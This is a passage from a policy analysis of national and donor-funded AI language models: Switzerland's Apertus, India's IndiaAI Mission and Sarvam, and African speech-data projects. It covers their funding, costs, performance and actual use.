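Training only on public data and respecting opt-outs cannot explain the whole gap. OLMo 2 is fully open and less than half the size, yet it beat Apertus in English knowledge and reasoning. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that Apertus had not yet been trained by trial and error, which improves mathematics and programming. They also suspect they set the large model's learning rate too low, and say a tight schedule kept them from testing it properly. The large model took about nine times as much computing to train as the small one but scored only slightly higher on several tests.

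It is less clear how much the legal restrictions themselves reduced performance. Galaxus reports that a study by the project's leaders found practically no loss on everyday tasks from respecting opt-outs. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that doing without some data affects performance. Both could be right, because commercial developers also use licensed and undisclosed collections that Apertus never had.

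Martin Jaggi, another project leader, told the IT company ti&m that fully open models were a few months behind open-weight ones, which were a few months behind the best commercial models. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds services on Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models. The table fits Magnolfi's estimate better, since the Llama and Qwen models in it were already nine to twelve months old when Apertus came out.

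Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, found that Apertus reproduced the biases of large commercial systems despite its openness. Its fine-tuning also relied on foreign models. The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 principles, but had Alibaba's Qwen3 judge how well Apertus's answers to controversial questions followed them.

Artificialy sees clear progress in translation, images and reasoning in version 1.5, but says Apertus still trails other open-weight models on tasks that need several independent steps. The Zurich software agency Liip found the new version's answers more useful, though less faithful to their sources than those of commercial models. Liip had not used Apertus for any client by September 2026.

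### Who uses it

Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026, but Lavrovsky knew of only about 70 outside deployments. Some users never report back, so the true number is higher. CSCS (2026), Jaggi and Ibrahim describe most of the uses below.

| User | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Canton of Ticino | Translating administrative documents | Regular service |
| Bajour, a Basel news site | Preparing a daily newsletter and searching parliamentary transcripts | Regular use |
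| CSCS | Access for Swiss academics | Service launched in July 2026 |
| Public AI, a non-profit | Access for the general public | Service since September 2025 |
| Federal Supreme Court | Not specified | Pilot |
| ZüriCityGPT | Answering questions about Zurich | Pilot |
| Current AI's Alpha Chat | Public chatbot | Experiment |
| MeditronFO, at EPFL | Building medical models | Research |

The canton of Ticino is the strongest case. Its migration office handles personal documents in many languages and cannot easily send them to a commercial service. The canton uses a version of Apertus fine-tuned for this work. Artificialy, which built the service, says it often prefers Apertus to other models for translation between the national languages. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but it could have built the service on Llama or Qwen.

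The services that give the public access to Apertus are small or experimental. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) promised 115,000 processor-hours for Apertus, enough to run 13 processors for a year. Current AI, an international partnership, built the chatbot Alpha Chat on Apertus in seven weeks. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* says the partnership chose Apertus after an independent review of open models' data sources, openness, governance and languages.

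None of these accounts mentions a bank or a hospital among the users. MeditronFO helps researchers build medical models, which is very different from using one to treat patients.

### Is a public model that trails the best worth having?

Apertus is most valuable for research. Jaggi counted more than 100 scientific publications based on it, and researchers can use it to study questions that require the training data, such as how a model comes to memorise text. Working on Apertus also trains people. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), argues that few students anywhere get to work on a modern model during their degree. If foreign companies stopped publishing weights, the skills gained from this work would mean Switzerland could pretrain again without starting from nothing.

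Legal certainty is a more limited benefit. The developers, advised by two lawyers from the firm Vischer, say Apertus meets the European Union's rules on training data, but this is their own assessment and a court could disagree. Legal certainty helps a company that wants to build a product on the model and show where the data came from. An office that mainly wants to keep documents confidential gains less, because any open-weight model on its own computers would keep them confidential. Netzwoche's *KI-Assistentin "Pia" zieht ins Parlament ein* (2026) reports that the Swiss parliament began a one-year pilot of an assistant called Pia in September 2026. Swisscom, the national telecoms company, runs Pia in Switzerland, which keeps the data in the country whichever model the assistant uses.

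Lavrovsky says Apertus was never meant to rival ChatGPT and is a foundation for others to adapt. This is a fair answer to people who expected a finished chatbot, but it makes the comparison with Llama and Qwen more important, since they are foundations too. A developer who doesn't need to see the training data has little reason to start from Apertus, the weaker model. The software around the model also matters. Liip's test service gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population partly because its search system had not picked the latest source.

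Keeping the model up to date may be the hardest part. Jaggi wants two releases a year. Schlag plans to make version 2.0 up to ten times larger, and if the computing grew in proportion, it would need 60 million processor-hours, or three years of the initiative's whole allowance. It should need much less, because the planned design uses only some of its parameters for each token, but even a fraction of that amount would leave less for other projects.

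Public money is also tight elsewhere. In September 2026 the Federal Chancellery cut its own AI plan from eight measures to six because of a smaller budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesverwaltung kündigt neue Priorisierung ihrer KI-Projekte an* (2026). The initiative behind Apertus depends heavily on a single public sponsor, as the American appropriate technology centres relied on one department. The ETH Board's CHF 20 million runs only until 2028, the year after version 2.0 is due.

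## India's national AI models

Whereas Switzerland paid universities to build one model and publish nearly everything about it, India is paying for about 20, many of them from private companies that keep the intellectual property. The best known of these companies, Sarvam AI, pretrained two models in India and published their weights in March 2026. Eight months later it also started selling access to Chinese models, and Indians argued again over which kinds of self-reliance are worth paying for.

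### What the IndiaAI Mission pays for

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion at the time). Over 40% of it subsidises computing, according to a researcher cited by Sahdev (2026) in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*. Private data-centre companies supply the processors, and the Mission pays part of the rent. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026), a government briefing, lists more than 38,000 graphics processors at under ₹100 an hour each, compared with over ₹200 abroad. Sahdev gives a typical price of ₹65, roughly 70 US cents.

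Sources differ on the size of the subsidy. According to the government briefing, grants and equity cover up to 25% of a start-up's computing costs. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes an unnamed person who said the Mission pays the whole cost of training a foundation model and 40% for other uses.

*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), citing a minister's reply in parliament, reports that the Mission had approved 9.3 million subsidised processor-hours for 237 projects by August 2026. All 38,000 processors could supply that in about ten days. Either this total excludes the model builders' hours, or most of the processors are used for other work. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) suggests that suppliers are also looking for customers abroad.

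More than 500 teams applied to build models. The Press Information Bureau listed twelve winners in December 2025, mostly start-ups, along with the IT company Tech Mahindra and BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals, eight of them for small language models. The results so far include a speech model from Gnani.ai and a video generator from Avataar AI. The newest, Chariot-1, came out on 26 November, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

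BharatGen received the most support, ₹900–989 crore (over $100 million), according to *From Proposals to Products*, a review by the policy institute IMPRI. Sarvam received access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 processors and a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore (about $12 million), according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

In return for the state's support, Sarvam gave the government debentures, a kind of loan that must later turn into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported in June 2026 that they would probably become 1–2% of a company valued at about $1.5 billion. That stake would be worth $15–30 million on paper, more than the subsidy cost, though nobody has confirmed the conversion. The public also got the weights of Sarvam's two large models, under a licence that lets anyone use and sell them. But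 the Mission pays for computing before anyone knows whether a model will find users, while Danish turbine owners recovered their money only if their machines produced power.

### What Sarvam and BharatGen have built

| Model | Released | Parameters | Parameters used for each token | How the team made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-1 | 2024 | 2 billion | All | Pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens |
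| Sarvam-M | May 2025 | 24 billion | All | Fine-tuned from Mistral Small, a French model |
| PARAM-1 (BharatGen) | 2025 | 2.9 billion | All | Pretrained on Hindi and English |
| Sarvam 30B | February 2026 | 30 billion | 2.4 billion | Pretrained on 16 trillion tokens |
| Sarvam 105B | February 2026 | 106 billion | About 10 billion | Pretrained |
| Param2 (BharatGen) | Early 2026 | 17 billion | 2.4 billion | Pretrained |

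Several of these details come from *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper that describes a Tamil model and compares earlier Indian ones. The three 2026 models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This saves processor time but not memory, because the whole model still has to be loaded.

The government chose Sarvam in April 2025 to pretrain an open model of 120 billion parameters, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (2025). A month later the company released Sarvam-M, which used French weights. It then pretrained its own 30B and 105B models, while AI Singapore took these steps in the opposite order. Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026) quotes Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, saying everything was "from scratch, with no data dependency". The models still depended on Nvidia for processors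 and technical help, and Nvidia became a shareholder in August 2026, as Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor*.

Sarvam describes its 105B model as close to the leading models on a range of tests, but the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis found a much larger gap. Its *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the 105B model 18 points on the firm's general index, the 30B model 12 and Sarvam-M 8, while the best models at the time scored above 50. The index mostly tests reasoning, coding and knowledge in English, so it would miss an advantage in Marathi or Odia. Differences in training compute explain part of the gap. Sarvam 30B used about a thirtieth of the computing that Alibaba used for Qwen3-32B, measured as training tokens times active parameters.

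BharatGen's case depends more on its choice of training text. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 25% of its training text reserved for Indian languages and a tokenizer designed around how those languages build words. The paper argues that developers should make these decisions before pretraining, because fine-tuning cannot fully make up for poor choices later. The model covered only Hindi and English, but Param2 added the rest of India's 22 officially listed languages.

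### What download counts measure

Sarvam-M's release started a public argument. Deedy Das, an American venture capitalist, pointed out that developers had downloaded it 23 times in two days, while a model by two Korean students had drawn about 200,000 downloads in a month. He called this "embarrassing" for a company he valued at $1 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model*. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, defended Sarvam in Outlook Business' *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu Weighs In on Sarvam-M*, saying instant success was not necessary.

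The comparison was unfair because it set two days of Sarvam-M downloads against a month of downloads for a small speech generator. It was also unfair because Sarvam-M is a 24-billion-parameter chat model that needs a powerful processor, while the speech generator runs on an ordinary gaming computer. But at 23 downloads every two days, Sarvam-M would still have reached only about 350 in a month, so Das was right that few developers wanted to run it themselves.

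The download count doesn't show whether anyone was using the model, which was also true of SEA-LION. Hugging Face counts requests for particular files. A program that downloads the model again every hour adds about 720 downloads a month, even if nobody reads its output. A call centre that copies the model once to eight servers adds eight and may then answer a million calls. People who use the model through Sarvam's website or paid service add none. DeepakNess' *Trying the Sarvam-M 24B Indic LLM* notes that most people want a finished product and would never download a model.

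Downloads are most useful for showing whether outside developers are interested enough to try a model. This matters for the Mission because it aims to provide a public foundation for others to build on. AIKosh, its platform for sharing data and models, had about 5,500 datasets and 251 models in December 2025 but only 26,000 downloads in all, an average of fewer than five per item.

Deedy Das, a Silicon Valley critic of the Indian startup Sarvam AI, changed his mind about the company in February 2026. Gupta (2026), in *Silicon Valley critic takes U-turn on Indian startup Sarvam AI*, quotes him saying "I was wrong". He was persuaded by Sarvam's tools for turning speech into text, text into speech and scanned pages into text, which he thought were the best available for Indian languages and reasonably priced.

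### Who uses the models

Sarvam 30B runs Samvaad, Sarvam AI's platform for automated conversations, according to the company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. In August 2026 the state of Maharashtra approved ₹11.26 crore (about $1.2 million) to bring Sarvam's tools into several departments (Jha 2026, *Maharashtra Approves ₹11.26 Crore Sarvam AI Deployment*). The minister's reply in parliament mentions 20 AI tools in use in public institutions, but these all came from developer competitions and need not use the Mission's models.

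Bhashini, an older government translation programme, offers more than 350 models for speech, translation and reading scanned text. Many callers and clerks may therefore already use Indian AI models that are not large language models.

None of these accounts gives the number of calls the tools answer, callers who get what they need or departments that renew their contracts. An approved budget shows only that an official wanted the tool. India's stove programme also had official support, and many of its stoves went unused. The Mission could easily collect figures on use and renewals by requiring the companies it supports to report them.

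### Gandhi's spinning wheel and Sen's objection

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, told a technology conference in Bengaluru in November 2026 that India exported cotton and imported cloth a century ago, and is now "exporting data and importing intelligence" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). Gandhi had responded to the cotton trade by promoting the charkha, a hand spinning wheel. Supporters of large national models have inherited his wish not to depend on foreigners, while supporters of smaller AI have inherited his preference for tools that fit the people who use them.

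After independence the state funded Gandhi's answer. It set up a national board for khadi, hand-spun and hand-woven cloth, in 1953 and a permanent commission in 1957. They lent money to producers and subsidised a discount for buyers. Planners expected the Ambar charkha, an improved spinning wheel with four spindles, to create village jobs without the expense of new mills.

The economist Amartya Sen analysed the spinning wheel in *Choice of Techniques* (1960). Sen judged a technique by its surplus, the value a worker adds minus the worker's wage, because a poor country can use the surplus to buy more equipment and employ more people later. Suppose, for example, that a spinner adds ₹150 of value in a year and earns ₹200. The wheel is cheap, but the state has to pay the missing ₹50 every year. A mill worker who adds ₹2,000 and earns ₹800 leaves ₹1,200 for new machines. Spending a given equipment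 budget on wheels creates more jobs at first, but those jobs last only as long as the subsidy. Sen accepted that work for people who would otherwise be idle has a value of its own, so a technique that leaves no surplus may still be worth some public money.

Sen returned to hand-spinning in his 1997 essay *Tagore and His India*, judging that it could survive on a wide scale only with heavy subsidies. He added that Gandhi's case for it was not only economic, since Gandhi also wanted better-off people to spin each day to identify with the poor.

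Later experience mostly supports Sen's view. The commission's engineers developed wheels with eight or more spindles, and in 2010 the government replaced the discount on sales with a payment based on production, part of which goes to spinners and weavers. Yet in the early 2020s khadi employed only about half a million people and made well under 1% of India's cloth. These workers, mostly village women, earned an income, and customers still value the cloth. But after almost 70 years the industry could not have survived without state support, let alone paid for its own growth.

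### Frugal AI

In November 2026, engineers at IIT Madras proposed that India adopt frugal AI instead of racing to match American and Chinese laboratories or relying permanently on foreign services. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan et al., 2026) defines frugal AI as meeting a fixed requirement with the fewest resources and a tested safety margin. Under the framework, a team first decides what the task needs and whether it needs AI at all, then chooses a model, starting with the smallest.

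Ravindran and colleagues list seven ways for developers to save on data, computing, the model itself and daily operation, including better training text, compressed models and looking up facts in a database so that the model does not have to memorise them. They also want every publicly funded programme to declare a ceiling on its total resource use, because greater efficiency encourages more use. This ceiling could conflict with their hope of reaching the whole population, since a successful advice line could hit it if calls grew tenfold. A limit per person served would make more sense.

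Ravindran and colleagues take sovereignty to mean being able to inspect, adapt, run and replace AI systems. They write that "India does not need a single sovereign supermodel" and would spend public money on datasets, tests, speech tools and translation that any department could use. They compare these shared resources to India's digital identity and payment systems. They do not insist on Indian tools for everything, and acknowledge using Anthropic's Claude and the American search tool Perplexity to help prepare the paper.

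### A crop-advice line in Tamil

One of the paper's examples is a service for farmers in Tamil Nadu. A decision tree, a fixed series of questions that needs very little computing, identifies a crop disease from soil data. A small language model running on local equipment then explains the result in conversational Tamil. Soil readings alone would seldom identify a disease, so a real service would also need to ask about the plant's symptoms. The table applies the paper's seven-point checklist to such a service.

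| Condition | What it would mean for the service |
|---|---|
| Show that AI does better than a rule or a form | If the tree has 40 possible results, agronomists can record 40 answers in Tamil. Only understanding the caller's own words needs AI |
| Write down the limits before choosing a model | Many farmers have basic phones that cannot run a model, so the service has to work as a voice call |
| Justify rejecting anything smaller | Try recorded answers, then a Tamil model of 2.5 billion parameters, then a general one of 30 billion |
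| Test in real conditions | Use village dialects, bad lines and background noise |
| Log resources for each useful result | Count rupees per correct diagnosis, not per call |
| Check total cost and where data goes before expanding | Include staff and phone charges, and keep farmers' details on Indian servers |
| Keep records, a fallback and human oversight | Pass unclear cases to an agricultural officer |

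Ravindran and colleagues propose "cost per user served" as a measure but give no figure. A rough estimate can assume that 100,000 farmers each ask 20 questions a year and that a model of about 30 billion parameters writes 300 tokens for each answer. AI Singapore measured 49 tokens a second on one H100 for a model of similar size, which gives about 600 answers an hour if the processor handles one at a time. The two million answers would take about 3,300 hours, so one processor could handle the average load. Renting it all year at the Mission's price of ₹65 an hour would cost ₹569,000, or about ₹6 a farmer.

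But farmers do not spread their questions evenly over time. If half the questions came in one month, during ten hours a day, the service would need six processors for that month, and the cost would rise to about ₹8 a farmer. At ₹200 an hour for each processor, it would be about ₹25, still well under a dollar. Speech recognition, a generated voice, and a tokenizer that splits Tamil words into too many pieces would each add to this.

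A smaller model could therefore save at most a few rupees per farmer a year. Soil tests, the agronomists who check the tree and the officers who take difficult calls would probably cost far more. Maharashtra's ₹11.26 crore would rent nearly 200 of these processors for a year, so much of that contract presumably pays for something other than computing. Stronger reasons to choose a small model are that it can run on a laptop in an office with no internet connection, and that staff can test a narrow task more thoroughly. Avoiding language models for tasks that don't need them saves more money than switching to a smaller one.

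India already has suitable small models. *Agaram 2.5B* describes one pretrained mainly for Tamil that can call other software, such as a decision tree. It has 2.5 billion parameters and needs about 1.3 to 5 gigabytes of memory. Sarvam 30B uses almost the same number of parameters for each token but needs at least 15 gigabytes.

### Large models or language data

The government wants Indian models so that AI does not remain in the hands of a few companies and countries, and argues that cheap computing lets start-ups and universities take part. India's size helps its case by spreading the cost. Sarvam's subsidy was about ₹0.7 per Indian, less than one US cent, and even BharatGen's was only about ₹7. A cost that would be a burden for Singapore or Switzerland is very small per person when 1.4 billion people might benefit, provided that a reasonable number of them use the models.

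Raghavan adds that some work needs very large models. Sarvam plans one with a trillion parameters for coding, cybersecurity and biology. It can raise money for this, having taken $345 million of the $399 million that investors put into Indian-language AI start-ups in 2026, according to *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Avik Das, 2026). But the larger model, which will cost many times more, will also have to compete with free foreign ones.

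Sahdev objects that the Mission subsidises the one input that gets cheaper anyway. Processors lose most of their value within a few years, while nobody abroad has much reason to collect speech and text in India's many languages and dialects. He would move money from computing to language data. He is right to ask whether something would happen without public money, but the answer does not entirely favour his proposal. Ravindran and colleagues cite a government survey that attributes India's slow progress to a worldwide shortage of processors, and a later fall in prices does not help a team that cannot rent processors now.

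Foreign companies have also begun to produce Indian-language text. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's paper on its newest open models, describes about 2.8 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, which other developers can reuse. Nvidia made them by translating English documents with Google's Gemma. Translated text can teach a model grammar and vocabulary, but it adds little that was not already written in English, and it includes no recordings of village speech. Sahdev's argument is therefore strongest for speech, dialects and original Indian writing, where public money would buy data that foreign companies are not already producing.

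The dispute sharpened on 16 November 2026, when Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that rents out AI models running on processors in India. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that six of its eight models were Chinese and one was Sarvam's own. Critics asked why a company with public support was promoting its rivals. According to the Hindi news report *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (Amar Ujala, 2026), the government denied that anyone had misused the Mission's help, and Sarvam said the service ran on processors bought with private money. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan instead blamed the government for backing a few companies without building the industry around them.

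Token Factory weakens part of Raghavan's argument, because a Chinese model running on Indian computers keeps data in the country just as well as an Indian model would.

Bordoloi defends the service as a way to pay for research. Sen's test applies here too. If renting out foreign models earns Sarvam more than it costs, the company can put the surplus into its own models and rely less on the state. Sarvam's models will be in much the same position as khadi if they always need a subsidy while the Chinese models bring in the customers. Sarvam has not published the figures needed to tell which is happening.

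## African-language models and their donors

Critics of India's AI programme wanted public money moved from processors to language data. In Africa, foreign donors have made language data a priority, and African researchers have led much of the work. Two projects alone have recorded about 23,000 hours of speech since 2021. Most of the money comes from outside the continent, in grants that last no more than a few years.

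Africa has more than 2,000 languages. *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* (Cheney, 2025) cites a study that found over 2,500 times as much data on the internet in English as in all of them combined. *African languages for AI* (Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare, 2025) attributes this gap to decades of policy that favoured colonial languages in schools, media and government. People speak many of these languages far more than they write them, so developers cannot rely on text from the web, and many projects start by recording speech.

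### Masakhane and Lelapa AI

Masakhane is a grassroots network of researchers working on African languages. ICTworks, a website about technology in development, credits it with building tests for 52 languages without a national supercomputer or a partnership with a big cloud company, but calls its funding "precarious". Masakhane's largest documented grant is $4,998,785 over 40 months for language models and tools, listed in the Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025).

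A related body, the Masakhane African Languages Hub, passes donors' money on to other teams. In January 2026 it invited proposals for datasets in 50 languages, with support from Google's charitable arm, the Gates Foundation, the British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026). In May it launched LINGUA Africa with Google, Microsoft and the Gates Foundation. Grants range from $50,000 to $250,000, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026). Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that more than 800 teams applied and 26 won. Their projects cover over 50 languages, dialects and sign languages, according to Whitehead's *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*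 (2026). Cash grants cannot total more than $6.5 million, and some winners receive only computing resources. The winners were announced in August, so there are few results yet.

Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg company, depends on investors and customers. *Lelapa brings AI talent back to Africa* reports that it raised $2.5 million from backers including Mozilla Ventures and Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean. That is less than 1% of what Sarvam raised in India in 2026. Lelapa's InkubaLM has about 0.4 billion parameters. In 2025 Lelapa announced that entrants in a competition had cut the model's size by 75% without reducing its performance. If the original used two bytes per parameter, it would shrink from about 0.8 to 0.2 gigabytes, small enough for a cheap phone.

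Lelapa sells Vulavula, a service that transcribes and translates speech and works out what a caller wants. In September 2026 its chief executive, Pelonomi Moiloa, said it would add a synthetic voice and languages from outside Africa (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Lelapa AI eyes faster, ambitious growth*). Moiloa wants more revenue to sustain the company's mission, and thinks the local start-up system is not designed for small businesses to succeed. Customers abroad may keep Lelapa in business, but they could also distract it from African languages.

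### The speech collections

According to Africanews (2025), African Next Voices recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa over two years, with $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation. Google's WAXAL (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) is larger, but most of it has no transcripts.

| Collection | Who paid | When | What the teams delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
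| African Next Voices, Kenya | Gates Foundation | Planned as a one-year pilot | 3,005 hours in 5 languages |
| African Next Voices, South Africa | Gates Foundation, with a gift from Meta | Released in 2025 | About 3,000 hours in 7 languages |
| WAXAL | Google | 2021–2024 | About 14,100 hours in 19 languages, 2,340 of them transcribed, plus 247 studio hours for synthetic voices |
| Kiriku Voice, Senegal | Partnership of the digital ministry, AI Hub Sénégal and the French embassy | 2026 | Over 210 hours in Wolof, Pulaar and Serer |

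The Kenyan figures come from *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) and Maseno University's *The African Next Voices Workshop*. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes the South African recordings, and allAfrica's *Plus de 210 heures de données vocales collectées en trois langues nationales* (2026) reports on Senegal.

### What an hour of speech costs

If the $2.2 million paid for all of African Next Voices, each recorded hour cost about $244. The actual cost was probably higher, because Meta's gift was in addition to that sum.

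The Kenyan team paid speakers about $16 for each hour of accepted recordings. It paid transcribers $38 an hour and reviewers $27, probably per hour of audio, since $38 for an hour's work would be many times Kenya's minimum wage. If so, an hour of transcribed speech cost about $81 in direct pay, a third of the $244. The rest would have covered staff, field trips, checks and a recording app that the team had to build.

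Recording people reading aloud avoids transcription but requires text. An hour of accepted read speech took 800 to 1,000 sentences, and the Kenyan team paid about 8 cents for each new or translated one. New text for one hour therefore cost $62–77, about as much as transcribing and reviewing an hour of unscripted speech. Having several people read the same text spreads the cost, but models trained on read speech transcribe ordinary talk poorly. Marivate and colleagues trained a model on an older South African collection of read speech. It got 14% of words wrong on similar recordings and 71% wrong on their own recordings, which include unscripted speech. A model trained on their recordings got 24% wrong on test recordings from the same collection and 29% wrong on the older collection.

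Transcription is especially slow in languages that few people write. Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025), in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, timed ten people transcribing Bambara, the main language of Mali. Even with a software-produced draft to correct, they needed 30 hours for each hour of speech in supervised conditions and 36 at home, where power cuts and poor connections interfered. Professionals need three to six hours for English. All nine transcribers who answered a survey had degrees, but six had studied written Bambara for less than three years, because Malian schools teach in French. At an assumed $3 an hour, the 36 hours would cost $108, within the $90–180 that American firms charge for an hour of English speech.

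Some recordings are also silence. The Malian team kept 423 hours of speech from 612 hours of Bambara recordings, according to *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025). At that ratio, $244 per recorded hour becomes about $350 per hour of usable speech.

Getting consent takes time too. Wanzare and colleagues found that many Kenyans did not want to give the ID and phone numbers needed for payment, doubted the project's intentions, or expected cash immediately. The team relied on respected local people to recruit contributors, and paid coordinators about $5 for each Maasai or Somali speaker who completed an hour.

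Each dialect needs its own speakers and checkers. The Kalenjin recordings cover two dialect groups that account for 60–70% of the language's speakers, and the Somali recordings cover only the standard dialect. Despite quotas, few contributors were over 50 and 64% had gone to college or university, so a model trained on these voices may work worst for older farmers with little schooling. Many people also mix languages when they speak. Bilingual transcribers for *AfriSwitch* (2026), a test of mixed speech in 16 languages and varieties, were paid $10–50 an hour.

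Marivate and colleagues tested how many hours of speech are enough by training the same model on 50, 150 and 250 hours of each of seven languages. The table shows the results averaged across the languages.

| Training speech per language | Average share of words wrong | Cost of the last 100 hours, at $244 an hour | Cost per percentage point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 26.9% | | |
| 150 hours | 19.6% | $24,400 | About $3,300 |
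| 250 hours | 17.9% | $24,400 | About $13,900 |

After the first 150 hours of recordings in one language, money for more would probably do more good in another language. But the training runs were short, and a longer run might get more out of the extra recordings. More hours also let a team include more accents. The South African team collected about 500 hours for each of five languages and 250 for the other two.

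Zameer Brey of the Gates Foundation told Cheney that covering about 40 African languages would take $50 million over four years. That is $1.25 million per language, enough for about 5,100 hours at $244 each if none of it were spent on text, models or services.

### Who pays, and for how long

The Gates Foundation has helped fund most of these projects. Its earlier grants include $3.3 million over 52 months for African voice technology (Gates Foundation, *Mozilla Foundation*, 2020) and $249,400 over 18 months for a speech-recognition test (Gates Foundation, *Makerere University College of Computing and Information Sciences*, 2024). The foundation paid for Kiswahili recordings together with German and British aid, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Common Voice Receives $3.4 Million Investment*.

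African governments have contributed less money to these projects. Senegal's ministry is a partner in a collection that would have cost about $51,000 at the African Next Voices rate. South Africa's government supplied text from one of its publications for people to read aloud.

Grants like these usually end soon after the data is delivered. Storing WAXAL's 1.7 terabytes of speech-recognition recordings would cost about $400 a year, assuming a price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month. But a technician to correct transcripts, answer users and retrain models might cost $20,000 a year. Appropriate Technology International had to look for other donors when its core funding fell.

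Some existing work already needs funding. The Kenyan team had transcribed only 60% of its unscripted Dholuo recordings, about 317 of 528 hours. Transcribing and reviewing the rest at the team's own rates would cost about $14,000.

By contrast, Ford Foundation's *Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* (2025) records $1 million in core support over three years for the Huniki Federation, a cooperative venture of African language start-ups. Core funding lets such a group decide whether it most needs a salesperson, a server or another dataset.

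Hours of recorded speech are an easy target to check, as installed stoves were in India, but a team can meet it without anyone building a useful service. Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare, who lead parts of African Next Voices, call collecting data "only step one". They want students and researchers to have lasting access to computing, training materials and suitable licences.

### What companies gain from open data

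The Kenyan and South African teams released their recordings under CC BY 4.0, a licence that lets anyone use the data commercially if they credit its creators. A company can therefore pay nothing for speech that cost donors $244 an hour and use it to train a product. Uyi Stewart of Data.org, a data charity, warned Cheney that without trained AI specialists in Africa, big technology companies might be the main users of such datasets.

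Companies can also gain customers from their gifts. According to ICTworks' *$250,000 for African Language AI Projects*, LINGUA Africa offers up to $400,000 in Microsoft and Google cloud credits, more than its maximum cash grant, and requires every project to contribute openly licensed resources. Credits cost a cloud company less than their face value, and a team that builds on one company's cloud may stay there after the credits run out. Meta gave five African teams $20,000 each to develop products with its Llama models, ITWeb reports.

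Brey defends openness by arguing that the data should be "a global good" for anyone building models. If Google uses the recordings to make its assistant understand isiZulu, isiZulu speakers benefit even though Google paid nothing. However, they get no income from the product and no say in how it works. WAXAL's African partners kept ownership of their recordings, but this gives them little to bargain with because the data is openly available.

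Two newer licences are meant to return some of the value. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) sets different terms for users in Africa or other developing countries than for users elsewhere, who may have to share benefits. The Esethu licence, which Lelapa developed with partners, reinvests licence fees in expanding the data and creating local jobs. Marivate and colleagues write that their choice of CC BY "underscores the shortcomings of standard licenses" for African data. The paper discloses that Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa.

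Paid licences are hard to sell when free data is available. The first dataset under the Esethu licence has nine hours of isiXhosa speech from eight people, while the South African collection offers about 500 hours free. A company will seldom pay for the smaller dataset unless it contains something the larger one lacks, such as medical conversations or a rare dialect. Donors who require open licences could allow teams to sell such specialised recordings separately.

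### The closure of the American aid agency

The US government dismantled USAID in 2025. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which USAID funded, was one of the first digital services affected. Its website went offline that January, after the government froze foreign aid.

In language AI, the best-documented effect of USAID's collapse was on other donors. USAID had belonged to the AI for Development Funders Collaborative, which coordinates aid for AI, and Cheney reports that the agency's collapse made the remaining members more eager to pool their money. In February 2025 the Gates Foundation and German, British and Canadian donors pledged $10 million for African languages, a fifth of what Brey thought necessary. By October, according to Diarra and colleagues, a collaborative of funders had announced over $100 million for AI in development, only part of it for languages.

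Funding therefore continued, but it now comes from fewer sources. The Gates Foundation already backed the Masakhane hub, LINGUA Africa and African Next Voices, so a change in its priorities would affect all three.

### Small models on cheap phones

ICTworks argues that African governments should give up on giant national models and put small, specialised ones on phones. A model with 3 billion parameters can beat one with 70 billion on a narrow task, and a university can afford to fine-tune the smaller model. On a phone, it can run without a signal and keep a patient's details private.

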